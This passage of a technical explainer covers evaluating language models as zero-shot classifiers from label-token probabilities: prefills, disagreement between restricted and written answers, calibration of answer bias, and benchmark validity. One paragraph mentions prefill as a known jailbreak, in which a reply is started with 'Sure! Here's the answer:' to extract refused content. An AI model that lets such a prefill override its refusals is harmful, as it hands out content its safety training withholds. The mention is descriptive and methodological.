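The prefill also reduced misinterpretation. On MMLU, ten times as many of Llama-3.1-8B's replies began with a letter, yet the number of different tokens that followed the letter fell from about 42 to about 5. Confidence calibration also mostly improved.

The researchers also tested whether a clearer instruction could replace the prefill, by adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt. For Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, this raised accuracy to 70.2 per cent, so the most impressive gain in the table was mostly achievable without a prefill. But on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the same instruction lowered the accuracy of six of the eight models by 11.5 to 29.9 points. The prefill never caused drops of that size on those questions.

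#### What a prefill can cost

Prefill lowered some scores. Gemma-7B's score on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, fell from 77.5 to 64.3 per cent. On Social IQa, a test about social situations, Ministral-8B's share of valid first tokens fell from 94.3 to 71.5 per cent, although the accuracy of its restricted choice rose slightly.

The wording of the prefill usually mattered little. Across ten versions, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one point for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, but nine points for Mistral-Nemo on Moral Stories. For Zephyr-7B and Phi-4, the paper also reports surprisingly large differences on three benchmarks between the standard prefill and the average of all ten, but one of the tables seems to have the two models' results swapped.

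The study also compared the accuracy of prefilled scores and written answers, using other language models to extract labels from the written answers. Accuracy was often similar. With Llama-3.1-70B as the extractor, the written answers were noticeably better only on MathQA and the harder part of ARC, where a model benefits from working through the problem before it answers. The researchers compared only overall accuracy and didn't check whether the prefilled token and the written answer gave the same option for each question.

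A more basic objection to prefill is that it changes the reply being tested. Prefill is also a known attack on safety training, in which someone starts the model's reply with a phrase like "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get content it would otherwise refuse to give. A prefill in a classification prompt could also suppress refusals. It would probably have turned many of Llama 2 7B's refusals on moral scenarios into letters. It also prevents replies such as "The review is mixed". That is acceptable if the aim is to find which class the model favours when it has to choose, but the score no longer describes what a user would see.

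#### Hosted models that reject a prefill

Anyone who runs an open model can add a prefill, but many Claude models no longer support it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, used to recommend prefilling to skip preambles and enforce formats. Its API reference, *Create a Message*, still illustrates prefilling with a multiple-choice question and the opening "The best answer is (", but warns that models without prefill support return an error.

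*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), from the software company Agno, reports that Claude models from 4.6 onward reject a prefill, including when they are served through Amazon and Google. If that is right, Haiku 4.5 is the only model on Anthropic's current list that still accepts a prefill and isn't marked for retirement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that the newest models return an error when given a prefill, and recommends putting format instructions in the system prompt instead.

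The API reference lists no parameter for requesting log-probabilities either. With Claude, a prefill could therefore only help an evaluator who reads written answers.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

Cook and Song's November 2026 comparison suggests that the problem is now much smaller, at least for prompts that clearly ask for only a label. They ran thirty scoring methods on five English datasets, two of customer requests and one each of newsgroup posts, film reviews, and claims to check against evidence. The table shows average accuracy for nine of the eleven models, leaving out the two Llama 3.2 models, which did far worse. In the restricted versions, the program allowed only tokens that could continue one of the labels.

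| Form of the label | Model writes freely | Restricted to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full class name | 0.724 | 0.723 |
| Letter | 0.671 | 0.667 |
| Full class name in JSON | 0.723 | 0.715 |
| Letter in JSON | 0.686 | 0.683 |

The two columns are nearly identical. Using letters instead of names loses 3 to 6 points, and the loss is about as large when the model writes freely, so restricting the tokens can't be the main cause. More likely, some models have trouble matching a class to its letter. The loss depends heavily on the model. For the smallest Gemma 4, accuracy with restricted tokens fell from 0.639 with names to 0.545 with letters. For Gemma 4 31B with JSON output, it fell from 0.802 to 0.798.

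The fact-checking dataset comes closest to one-token classification, because its three labels differ at the first token. With plain-text labels, switching between free and restricted answers changed whether each of the nine models was right on at most 0.21 per cent of the claims. This is far below the mismatch rates of 2024. The models are better at following instructions, and Cook and Song's prompts also repeat the permitted labels at the end.

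These results come from only one prompt for each combination of method and dataset, with reasoning switched off, so they don't establish that token scores are safe with other prompts or tasks. A 2026 cybersecurity audit found gaps of up to 40.9 points between the two scoring methods.

#### Confidence in the written answer

Token probabilities have an advantage that the accuracy table doesn't show. Cook and Song used AUROC to measure how well each method's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative. This AUROC doesn't measure how well the scores separate one class from another.

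Most methods based on token probabilities averaged about 0.76. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.59 to 0.66, and agreement among ten sampled replies gave 0.57. Letters in JSON had the highest average, 0.766, despite their lower accuracy.

An evaluator can also combine the methods by letting the model write its answer and then asking it, in a second prompt, whether that answer is correct. The probability of "True" relative to "False" serves as the confidence. This method averaged 0.741. It leaves the written label unchanged, so there is no mismatch, but it requires a second run and gives no probabilities for the other classes.

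### Why equal accuracy can hide disagreement

Two methods can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many items. Let a be the share of items that only the restricted choice gets right, and b the share that only the written answer gets right. Then

accuracy(restricted) − accuracy(written) = a − b, and

mismatch rate ≥ a + b.

The difference in accuracy is small whenever a and b are similar, even if both are large. Suppose both methods classify 80 of 100 film reviews correctly. They could misclassify the same 20 reviews and never disagree, or each misclassify a different 20 and disagree about 40.

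With two classes and a usable label in every reply, the mismatch rate equals a + b, because when both methods are wrong, they must have chosen the same label. With more classes, the two methods can choose different wrong labels, which adds to the mismatch rate.

Cook and Song report a and b for every model and dataset. These examples, in per cent of items, compare restricted and free answers in JSON:

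| Model and dataset | Only restricted right (a) | Only free right (b) | Change in accuracy (a − b) | Items affected (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, film reviews | 1.49 | 0.81 | +0.68 | 2.30 |
| Qwen3 14B, film reviews | 7.47 | 8.91 | −1.44 | 16.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fact-checking | 32.25 | 35.92 | −3.67 | 68.17 |

Scoring the token and reading the written answer give similar accuracy for Qwen3 14B, but for about one review in six, one method is right and the other is wrong. For Llama 3.2 1B, this happens with two thirds of the claims, although accuracy differs by less than four points. Some of the free answers may have counted as wrong because the program couldn't read them.

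The restricted version also prefilled the start of the JSON with tokens copied from three of the model's own replies, which may explain some of the disagreement. With plain-text labels and no prefill, Qwen3 14B showed no such disagreement on the same reviews.

Whether these disagreements matter depends on how someone uses the labels. They may cancel out in an average over thousands of reviews, but a wrong label can still send a customer's complaint to the wrong department. They also distort any analysis of the mistakes. If the restricted choice misses favourable reviews and the written answers miss unfavourable ones, the evaluator would report the wrong weakness even if the accuracy were right.

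### How to audit a sample of written replies

Written replies for a few hundred items, rather than the whole dataset, are usually enough to find out whether the mismatch is rare or common.

1. **Draw the sample at random.** Include every dataset and every model, since the mismatch rate varies so much between them. Items with a low label mass or a margin near zero are good places to look for problems, but they belong in a separate sample because they would inflate the estimate.
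2. **Let the model reply in full.** Use the same prompt, template and system message as for the token scores, and pick the most probable token at each step. The length limit must be generous enough for an explanation. If the token scores use a prefill, generate one set of replies with it and one without, because only the latter shows what the model does unaided.
3. **Label the replies without looking at the token scores or the true classes.** Besides the classes, allow for refusals, replies that choose several classes, replies that choose none, and replies that hit the length limit. Wang and colleagues found examples of most of these, including one reply that chose "C" or "D". A program can do the labelling if somebody checks a part of its work by hand.
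4. **Count the mismatches and give a range.** With 20 mismatches in 200 items, the estimate is 10 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 15 per cent. Even a sample of 200 with no mismatches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. Where true classes are available, report a and b as well.
5. **Sort the mismatches by cause.** If most replies open with a preamble, a clearer instruction or a prefill may help. If a label word has a second meaning, a different verbalizer is the better remedy. If the model explains its way to a different answer, the task may need reasoning, and no choice of label token will fix that. Refusals need a decision about what the test is supposed to measure.
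6. **Repeat the audit on new items after any change.** Reusing the old sample would favour a remedy that happens to suit those items. If the mismatch rate remains high, the evaluator should score the written answers for the whole dataset.

When auditing the film review, the evaluator would record a restricted choice of "No", a written answer of "positive", and a preamble as the cause of the mismatch. A single case proves little, but if 30 of 200 reviews show the same pattern, the evaluator should rewrite the prompt before reporting accuracy.

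## Correcting a model's lean towards one answer

Many models lean towards one answer whatever the text, and this lean is called the answer prior. It can affect the scored token more than the review does, even when that token matches the model's written reply. In the film-review example, the restricted choice was No by 0.09 to 0.06, and a modest lean towards No could account for a gap that small.

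An evaluator who can estimate the lean can subtract it from the model's scores. Most papers call this calibration, although it is meant to improve the labels rather than make the model's confidence more accurate.

### Signs of an answer prior

The simplest check is to count the predictions. If half of 200 reviews are positive but the model answers No to 150 of them, it probably leans towards No. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues counted GPT-3's predictions on DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics. Without solved examples, the model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It also tended to choose a topic more often when the topic's name was more common in ordinary text (a correlation of 0.67).

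This check requires the true class shares, or a good estimate of them. Accuracy can't replace it. Guo and Yuan point out in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) that a model that gives every text the same label scores about 50 per cent on a balanced two-class test, the same as a model that guesses.

Another check, which needs no labels, is to replace the review with something empty, such as "N/A", and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the template and the system message. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a sentiment prompt with one positive and one negative example. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent, although an input without content should favour neither label.

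A lean can also show up when the label words have nothing to do with the text. Guo and Yuan asked five models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, to label sentences "circle" or "square". Without any solved examples, all five gave "circle" an average probability between 0.70 and 0.83.

#### Swapping the letters

If letters stand for the classes, the evaluator can swap them and see whether the answer changes. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* reports how far the probability of the same verdict moved when A and B traded places:

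| Model | Average change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 |

A 23-point change can turn a probability of 0.60 for "true" into 0.37. The average counts changes in both directions, so part of it may be inconsistency rather than a preference for one letter. Option A was also always listed first, so a preference for the letter would look the same as a preference for the first option.

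The researchers assigned the letters to True and False at random, so over a whole dataset the pull towards A helps True about as often as it helps False. This turns the bias into noise, but the pull still distorts each individual answer.

An evaluator who needs the right label for every item can run both assignments and average the two margins. Suppose the margin for True would be 0.5 with no pull towards either letter, and the pull towards A is 1.2. The measured margins are 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 when A means True and 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 when B does. The two runs give opposite labels, but their margins average 0.5. Averaging requires a second forward pass and removes only a lean towards a letter or its position. It doesn't remove a lean towards one verdict, like the one Huang found in GPT-5.6-Luna.

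### One rule with different thresholds

Without a correction, the evaluator predicts Yes when the log-odds margin m is above zero. Guo and Yuan show that the usual corrections all fit one rule:

predict Yes if m > c,

where c estimates the margin that the model would produce without evidence for either class. The methods differ in how they set c.

| Method | Threshold c | What it needs besides the prompt and the item |
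|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | nothing |
| Contextual calibration | margin on an empty input | a few extra runs per prompt |
| Domain-context calibration | average margin on random words from similar texts | unlabelled texts and about 20 extra runs |
| Batch calibration | average margin over the test batch | the other test items |
| Fitted threshold | value that gives the highest accuracy on labelled examples | true labels |

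With each of these methods, c is the same for every review, so the correction doesn't change the order of the reviews from most to least positive.

#### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues divide each label's probability by its probability on an empty input, much as Holtzman and colleagues do with a neutral context. If p₀ stands for the probabilities on the empty input, Yes wins when

ln(p(Yes) / p(No)) > ln(p₀(Yes) / p₀(No)).

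The left side is m and the right side is c. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string.

Suppose that in the film-review example the prompt with an empty review gives Yes 0.02 and No 0.08. Then

c = ln(0.02 / 0.08) = −1.386, and

m = ln(0.06 / 0.09) = −0.405.

Since −0.405 is above −1.386, the answer changes to Yes, which is correct. The corrected probability is

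1 / (1 + exp(−(m − c))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.981)) = 0.727.

The rescaled probability of Yes is 0.20 without the review and 0.40 with it, so the review doubles the probability of Yes, even though No is still more likely.

The correction assumes that the model should give Yes and No equal probability on an empty input. But the question is whether the review is positive, and for an empty review No is arguably the right answer. Some of the −1.386 may therefore reflect a correct answer rather than a lean. Asking for "positive" or "negative" would avoid this problem. A chat model may also start to reply that the review is missing, which leaves very little probability for either label. The evaluator should check the label mass on the empty input before trusting the ratio.

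#### Estimating the lean from real text

Domain-context calibration replaces the empty input with random words from texts of the same kind, because a field's vocabulary can favour one label even when the words make no sense together. According to *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023), the method repeatedly draws as many words as an average text contains and averages the results.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, batch calibration, averages the model's scores over a batch of real test items and subtracts that average from each item's score. It needs no extra runs, and about ten unlabelled items were enough for good results in one of their experiments. But an item's label depends on the other items in its batch. For example, the film review, with its margin of −0.405, counts as positive in a batch with an average margin of −1 and as negative in a batch with an average of 0.

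An evaluator who has labelled examples can set c to the value that works best on them. For one sentiment prompt that pushed GPT-3 towards "Positive", Zhao and colleagues found that raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.68 (c = 0.75) gave an accuracy of 94 per cent. Zhou and colleagues instead multiplied the batch average by a factor chosen on labelled data, which raised average accuracy over 13 tasks only from 74.3 to 75.3 per cent.

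#### Applying a threshold without seeing the probabilities

Some commercial interfaces hide the probabilities but let users add a constant to the logits of chosen tokens. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* shows that this is enough to apply any threshold. Subtracting c from the logit of Yes makes the model write Yes exactly when m is above c. In the film-review example, the evaluator would add 1.386 to the logit of Yes. Adding another 50 to the logits of both labels keeps the model from writing other words, such as "The".

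The researchers checked this on 4,000 queries to open models, and each time the model wrote the letter that the threshold predicted. An evaluator can find c for contextual calibration by sending the empty input several times with different constants and seeing where the answer flips.

### Results with short labels

Zhao and colleagues tested contextual calibration on GPT-3 models of several sizes. These are the accuracies in per cent without solved examples, before and after the correction:

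| Dataset | Task | 2.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | news topics | 44.7 → 63.2 | 43.9 → 73.9 |
| TREC | types of question | 31.0 → 38.8 | 47.4 → 57.4 |
| CB | whether one text implies another | 44.6 → 50.0 | 30.4 → 48.2 |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 44.8 → 49.5 | 57.8 → 57.8 |
| SST-2 | film reviews | 57.2 → 71.4 | 71.6 → 75.8 |
| DBPedia | encyclopedia topics | 36.0 → 38.7 | 22.0 → 59.7 |

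Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve cases and stayed the same in the other. The prompts for five of the six datasets already named the permitted answers, so naming them wasn't enough to remove the lean. But these were base models, and a chat model tuned to follow instructions may need less correction.

The choice of empty input also affects how much the correction helps. On AG News, accuracy was 48.5 per cent without the correction, 57.3 with "abc" as the input, 64.5 with "N/A" and 66.5 with the average of three inputs. Every input tested raised accuracy, by 9 to 18 points.

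Zhou and colleagues found contextual calibration much less reliable. They compared the methods on 13 tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, using one solved example per class. This table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

For the smaller model, contextual calibration lowered accuracy most on QNLI, where the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Accuracy fell from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that "N/A" isn't neutral when it fills both slots, because the two texts are then identical and the model leans towards the answer that they belong together. The correction then subtracts a lean that real items don't have. Filling the slots with random words also lowered accuracy, to 65.6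 per cent.

But a correction that helps one model can hurt another on the same data. On CB, which also consists of text pairs, contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy by 18 points but lowered PaLM 2-S's by 16.

Batch calibration had the best average for both PaLM models, but it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on three of the tasks, by 1.6 to 3.0 points.

### When the labels differ in length

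Contextual calibration can fail completely when some labels are much longer than others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tested it on eight datasets with 4 to 150 classes. The prompts ended in "Label:" and didn't list the classes. For Llama 3.1 8B without solved examples, the average macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, was:

| Method | Average macro-F1 |
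|---|---|
| Probability of the whole label, uncorrected | 30.6 |
| Length-normalised score, uncorrected | 24.9 |
| Contextual calibration of the whole-label probability | 5.7 |
| Length-aware correction | 46.7 |

The cause is the division. A long label has a tiny probability on an empty input, and dividing by a tiny number gives a large result. Take an invented article about a football match and two labels, "sport" with one token and "science and technology" with three:

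| | sport | science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the article | 0.20 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Probability on empty input | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 |
| Contextual calibration (ratio) | 4 | 8 |
| Length-aware correction | 4 | 2 |

After the article, the model is 200 times as likely to write "sport" as "science and technology", yet contextual calibration chooses "science and technology". Each of the long label's three tokens is only twice as probable with the article as without it, but multiplying the three ratios gives 8. The length-aware method, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call normalized contextual calibration, takes the n-th root of a label's probability before dividing, where n is the label's number of tokens. This reduces the 8 to its cube root, 2, so "sport" gets the higher score.

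On AG News, which has four equally common classes, contextual calibration scored exactly 10.0 for all five models in the study. A classifier that always chooses the same class would get this score, because its F1 would be 40 for that class and 0 for the other three. The correction had apparently put every article in one class, presumably the one with the longest name, "Science and Technology".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also built an extreme case, using Llama 3.1 8B with a few solved examples in the prompt. They added the long opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities* to the five usual sentiment classes. For a product review correctly labelled "very positive", the novel's opening had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ before calibration. Contextual calibration raised it to 0.99. The length-aware method gave the opening 0.04 and the right label 0.81.

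Other ways of estimating the lean don't solve this. With five solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.2 without a correction, 17.7 with domain-context calibration and 22.2 with batch calibration. When the researchers normalised for length first, it scored 65.6 and 65.9 with those two methods.

None of this is a reason to avoid correcting the scores for Yes and No. When every label has one token, the n-th root changes nothing, so the length-aware method is identical to contextual calibration.

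Even the length-aware method can make results worse. When the prompt included five solved examples, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on AG News from 83.8 to 78.0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the drop to the examples, which had already shown the model every class and left little to correct. If they are right, correction should also help less when the prompt lists the classes, but GPT-3 gained a lot on AG News with such a prompt.

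### Testing the corrections on models that give one answer

Guo and Yuan tested the corrections on what they call label collapse, a severe form of the lean in which a model gives nearly every text the same label. They combined two ordinary left-to-right models and three diffusion models with 20 pairs of label words, and put eight solved examples in each prompt. Of the 86 combinations they could score, 45 had collapsed, meaning that the model gave at least 80 per cent of the texts the same label. They counted a correction as a repair if it brought that share below 80 per cent.

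| Correction | Collapsed combinations repaired |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Subtracting the same text's margin without solved examples | 4 of 45 |
| Batch calibration | 45 of 45 |
| Length-normalised scoring of the whole label | 0 of 15 |

The perfect result for batch calibration overstates how well the method works. Subtracting the average almost guarantees that some texts fall on each side of the threshold, so the predictions become more balanced even if they are random. Accuracy is a better test, and it recovered in 36 of the 45 combinations. In the other nine, the margins contained no usable information about the text once the lean was removed.

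Contextual calibration mostly failed because the empty input showed only part of the lean. For example, if the margins average 4 and the empty input has a margin of 2, subtracting 2 still leaves an average of 2, and nearly every text still gets the same label. Among the most severe collapses, the correction never worked when the empty-input margin was less than 55 per cent of the average margin. When it was at least 80 per cent, it worked in four cases out of five.

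The zero for length-normalised scoring is harder to interpret. Guo and Yuan attribute this method to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, whose original version also divides by the empty-input score. With two labels of equal length, the original always gives the same answer as contextual calibration, which rebalanced all four models that had collapsed on "positive" and "negative". The new test included that pair, so it probably normalised for length without the division. The result suggests that label length didn't cause the collapse, but it isn't a fair test of the full method.

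With four classes instead of two, the gap was even wider. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases and contextual calibration 49.

These prompts included solved examples, so they weren't zero-shot. Solved examples can create or reverse a lean, and contextual calibration might do better without them. The two-class tests also had equal numbers of both classes, which is ideal for batch calibration.

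### How unequal classes mislead batch calibration

The average margin of a batch depends on the model's lean and on how many items of each class the batch contains. Let b be the lean, π the share of positive reviews, and d the average distance of each class from the lean, with positive reviews above it and negative ones below. Then

average margin = b + d(2π − 1).

If half the reviews are positive, the second term is zero and the average equals the lean. Otherwise, batch calibration also subtracts some of the real difference between the classes.

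In an invented example, a model ranks 100 reviews perfectly. Without a lean, half of the positive reviews have a margin of 3 and half a margin of 1, while half of the negative reviews have a margin of −1 and half a margin of −3, so d is 2. A lean of −2 lowers every margin by 2.

| Positive reviews | Lean b | Average margin, used as c | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
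| 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | −2 | −2 | 75% | 100% |
| 90 | 0 | 1.6 | 100% | 55% |
| 90 | −2 | −0.4 | 55% | 55% |

In the third row, the model has no lean and makes no mistakes. The average margin is 1.6 only because most reviews are positive, but the correction treats it as a lean towards Yes. The 45 positive reviews with a margin of 1 fall below the threshold, and accuracy drops to 55 per cent. In the last row, the lean towards No and the surplus of positive reviews nearly cancel out in the average, so the correction is much too small to fix any of the mistakes.

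This matters for many practical tasks, because phishing emails and toxic comments are usually rare. An evaluator who knows that about 2 per cent of emails are phishing can set c so that the model flags about 2 per cent of all emails.

Prototypical calibration, which Zhou and colleagues also tested, fits a separate bell-shaped cluster of scores for each class and estimates each cluster's size, so it doesn't assume that the classes are equally common. But it needed more than 500 unlabelled items before its results settled, and its average accuracy was 5 to 7 points below that of batch calibration.

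### Which corrections are still zero-shot

A strict zero-shot claim means the evaluator used only the instruction, the class names and the item. Contextual calibration and averaging over swapped letters both meet this standard, because they only require running the same model on variants of the prompt.

Domain-context calibration needs unlabelled texts from the same field. Batch calibration needs the other test items and works best if the classes are about equally common. Zhou and colleagues call batch calibration zero-shot because it uses no labels, which is reasonable for a test on a fixed dataset. But someone classifying a single email can't use it until other emails have arrived. Setting c to match known class shares uses information about the true labels, even if nobody has labelled any items. Fitting a threshold on labelled examples is a small amount of supervised training, so the result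 is no longer zero-shot.

The choice of correction can also depend on labels. An evaluator who tries four corrections and reports the most accurate one has used the test labels to choose it. Zhao and colleagues chose to average three empty inputs because that gave the best results on AG News, so their 30-point gain for the largest model on that dataset may be slightly too high. They then used the same average on the other five datasets, which had no part in the choice.

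## What a zero-shot accuracy figure measures

Suppose an evaluator has settled the template, the label words and any correction for the model's lean, and the model classifies 80 per cent of the film reviews correctly. Most readers will take this to mean that the model can judge whether a review is favourable. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The labels capture the ability, so a model that couldn't judge reviews would get many of them wrong.
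2. The model understood the question as the evaluator meant it.
3. The label tokens express the model's judgement of the review.
4. The threshold between Yes and No is fair.
5. One forward pass is the relevant condition, so it doesn't matter what the model could do with time to reason.

A low score shows that a model can't do the task only if the labels are good, the model understood the question and the threshold was fair. A misunderstood question or an unfair threshold usually makes a capable model look worse than it is, while poor labels can make an incapable model look capable.

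This is a problem of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

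### Do the labels capture the ability?

The rules used to assign labels may not match the ability an evaluator wants to measure. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) labels requests to an AI assistant by whether they change anything in an outside system. The rule follows the literal verb, so "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user wants to book a room. A model that considers what the user wants could therefore be marked wrong.

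Some labels come from another model. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, had Qwen3-32B assign emotions to about 400,000 short texts, many of which it had also rewritten or generated. Accuracy on these texts therefore measures how often a classifier agrees with Qwen3-32B, which may differ from how often it agrees with people.

A model can also reach a correct label by a shortcut. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to predict from hospital discharge summaries which cancer patients would die within 90 days. The summaries mention when a patient is going to a hospice, and 149 of the 176 such patients in the test set died. A model could label those 149 correctly from the word "hospice" alone, so Zhan and colleagues repeated the analysis without the hospice patients. The AUROC, here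 the chance that a patient who died has a higher risk score than one who survived, fell only from 0.858 to 0.840, so this shortcut explains little of the result.

The best defence of imperfect labels is that they only need to be good enough for the claim being made. People mostly agree on whether a film review is favourable, so 80 per cent accuracy is decent evidence about a model's ability to judge that. It is much weaker evidence about "understanding emotion" or "reading comprehension". Similarly, Bean and colleagues consider the maths test GSM8K generally valid as a measure of solving school maths problems, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning.

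An evaluator can test the broader claim with several datasets. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two classic criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give related scores (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate one ability from another (discriminant validity). Across models, scores on film reviews should correlate more strongly with scores on product reviews than with scores on an unrelated task that also uses Yes and No. If the correlation with the unrelated task is stronger, the film review test is probably measuring how well models handle Yes/No questions.

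### Did the model understand the question?

Zhan and colleagues also show how much results can depend on whether a prompt explains its labels. One of their prompts, taken from an earlier study, asked for POSITIVE or NEGATIVE without explaining that POSITIVE meant survival and NEGATIVE meant death. With that prompt, Qwen3-8B classified 46.9 per cent of patients correctly, on average across 11 types of cancer. With a longer prompt that explained the labels, it classified 75.1 per cent correctly. The AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.858, so the longer prompt also improved the ranking of patients. The prompts differed in other ways, such as how they described the model's role, so explaining the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

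*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) also examines underspecified prompts as a source of unstable results, and recommends combining instructions with solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples, so its instructions have to be complete.

If the prompt resembles what users would write, it is fair to count understanding the question as part of the task, because users won't word their questions perfectly either. A sensible rule is to give the model every definition that the human annotators had, since it is unfair to give them a page of definitions and the model one sentence.

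### Do the label tokens express a judgement?

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) suggests that even when an evaluator reads probabilities instead of written answers, the result depends on how the model answers questions as well as on what it knows.

Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned English grammar. The direct way is to compare the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The other is to ask the model whether a sentence is good English and compare the probabilities of Yes and No. Both use probabilities, but the second also requires the model to report a judgement about the sentence. One-token classification requires this too, so in Hu and Levy's terms it is prompting, even though the evaluator never reads a written reply.

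Hu and Levy tested six models on predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging single sentences and comparing two sentences. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The further a task and its wording were from plain next-word prediction, the less the prompted answers agreed with the direct measurements. They conclude that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

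The threshold between Yes and No may explain some of the gap on single sentences. The direct method always compared two sentences, so any general bias cancelled out, but each Yes or No answer was scored on its own. When the prompt showed both sentences and asked the model to answer 1 or 2, accuracy rose for every model that was above chance.

Linguists distinguish people's competence from their performance. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities for sentences could count as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. They also discuss an opposing view from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a failure can't be blamed on the circumstances. Katzir's view has some appeal for someone who wants to use the model as a classifier, because knowledge that doesn't affect the model's answers is of no use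 to them. But his view makes it hard to explain why a model that fails on a question can succeed when the question is worded better.

Hu and Levy tested no chat models, and later results are more mixed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell where a character believes an object is after someone has moved it. Twenty-one instruction-tuned models averaged 59.4 per cent accuracy when completing a plain sentence and 62 per cent when answering a question in their chat template, though the best models didn't improve. In the question format, the reply began with a prefill such as "David thinks the wine is in the", so the model still only had to finish a sentence.

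#### Ninety-five models, two ways of choosing

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They tested 95 open models, including base and instruction-tuned versions, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. The models ranged from about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters.

For the likelihood test, another model, gpt-oss-20b, turned every answer option into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. Each tested model then read every statement separately, without the question or the other options. Its choice was the statement with the lowest perplexity,

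perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), where i runs over the N tokens of the statement.

A low perplexity means that the model assigns the wording a high probability. In the prompted test, the prompt contained the question and all its options, and the model answered with the letter of one option.

Statement accuracy rose slowly with model size, stayed within a fairly narrow range and was almost the same for base and tuned models. Prompted accuracy rose steeply. Small models often did worse when prompted than when the researchers ranked statements, while large models did far better. Tuned models reached the crossover, where prompted accuracy overtakes statement accuracy, at a smaller size than base models. The crossover came at a larger size on the science questions of SciQ, where statement accuracy was already between 65 and 85 per cent, than on OpenBookQA.

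The control experiment by Bondielli and colleagues matters most for one-token classification. On 51 of the models, they scored each option as a continuation of a prompt that contained the question and all the options, which is the ordinary way to score options by probability. These scores rose with model size much as prompted accuracy did. The slopes weren't significantly different (p = 0.58), and the correlation between the two measures was 0.54. One-token scores therefore seem to depend on the same ability to select an answer as written replies do.

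I would only say "seem", because failing to find a difference between slopes doesn't prove that they are equal. A correlation of 0.54 also allows considerable disagreement about particular models.

Bondielli and colleagues interpret the results to mean that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to turn its weak preferences among statements into a definite answer, and does less to change the preferences themselves. They don't claim that prompted gains are unrelated to knowledge.

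But the slow growth of statement accuracy may partly reflect a poor measure. A false statement in familiar words can be easier to predict than a true one with a rare name. The model also can't compare the options as it can when prompted, and Bondielli and colleagues admit that this makes prompting the easier task. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so the words that the statements share dilute the difference between them. This probably helps explain why the best and second-best statements usually had almost the same perplexity.

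The statements were fairly good. In a sample of 900, two AI judges found that 99 per cent kept the meaning of the question and answer, and one judge found a shared sentence pattern in 95 per cent of the sets. A bigger limitation is that developers often don't publish how they trained a model, so the study can't cleanly separate the effects of size, training data and tuning. The study also used only multiple-choice questions and open models, so the crossover may not be in the same place for film reviews.

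### Is the threshold fair?

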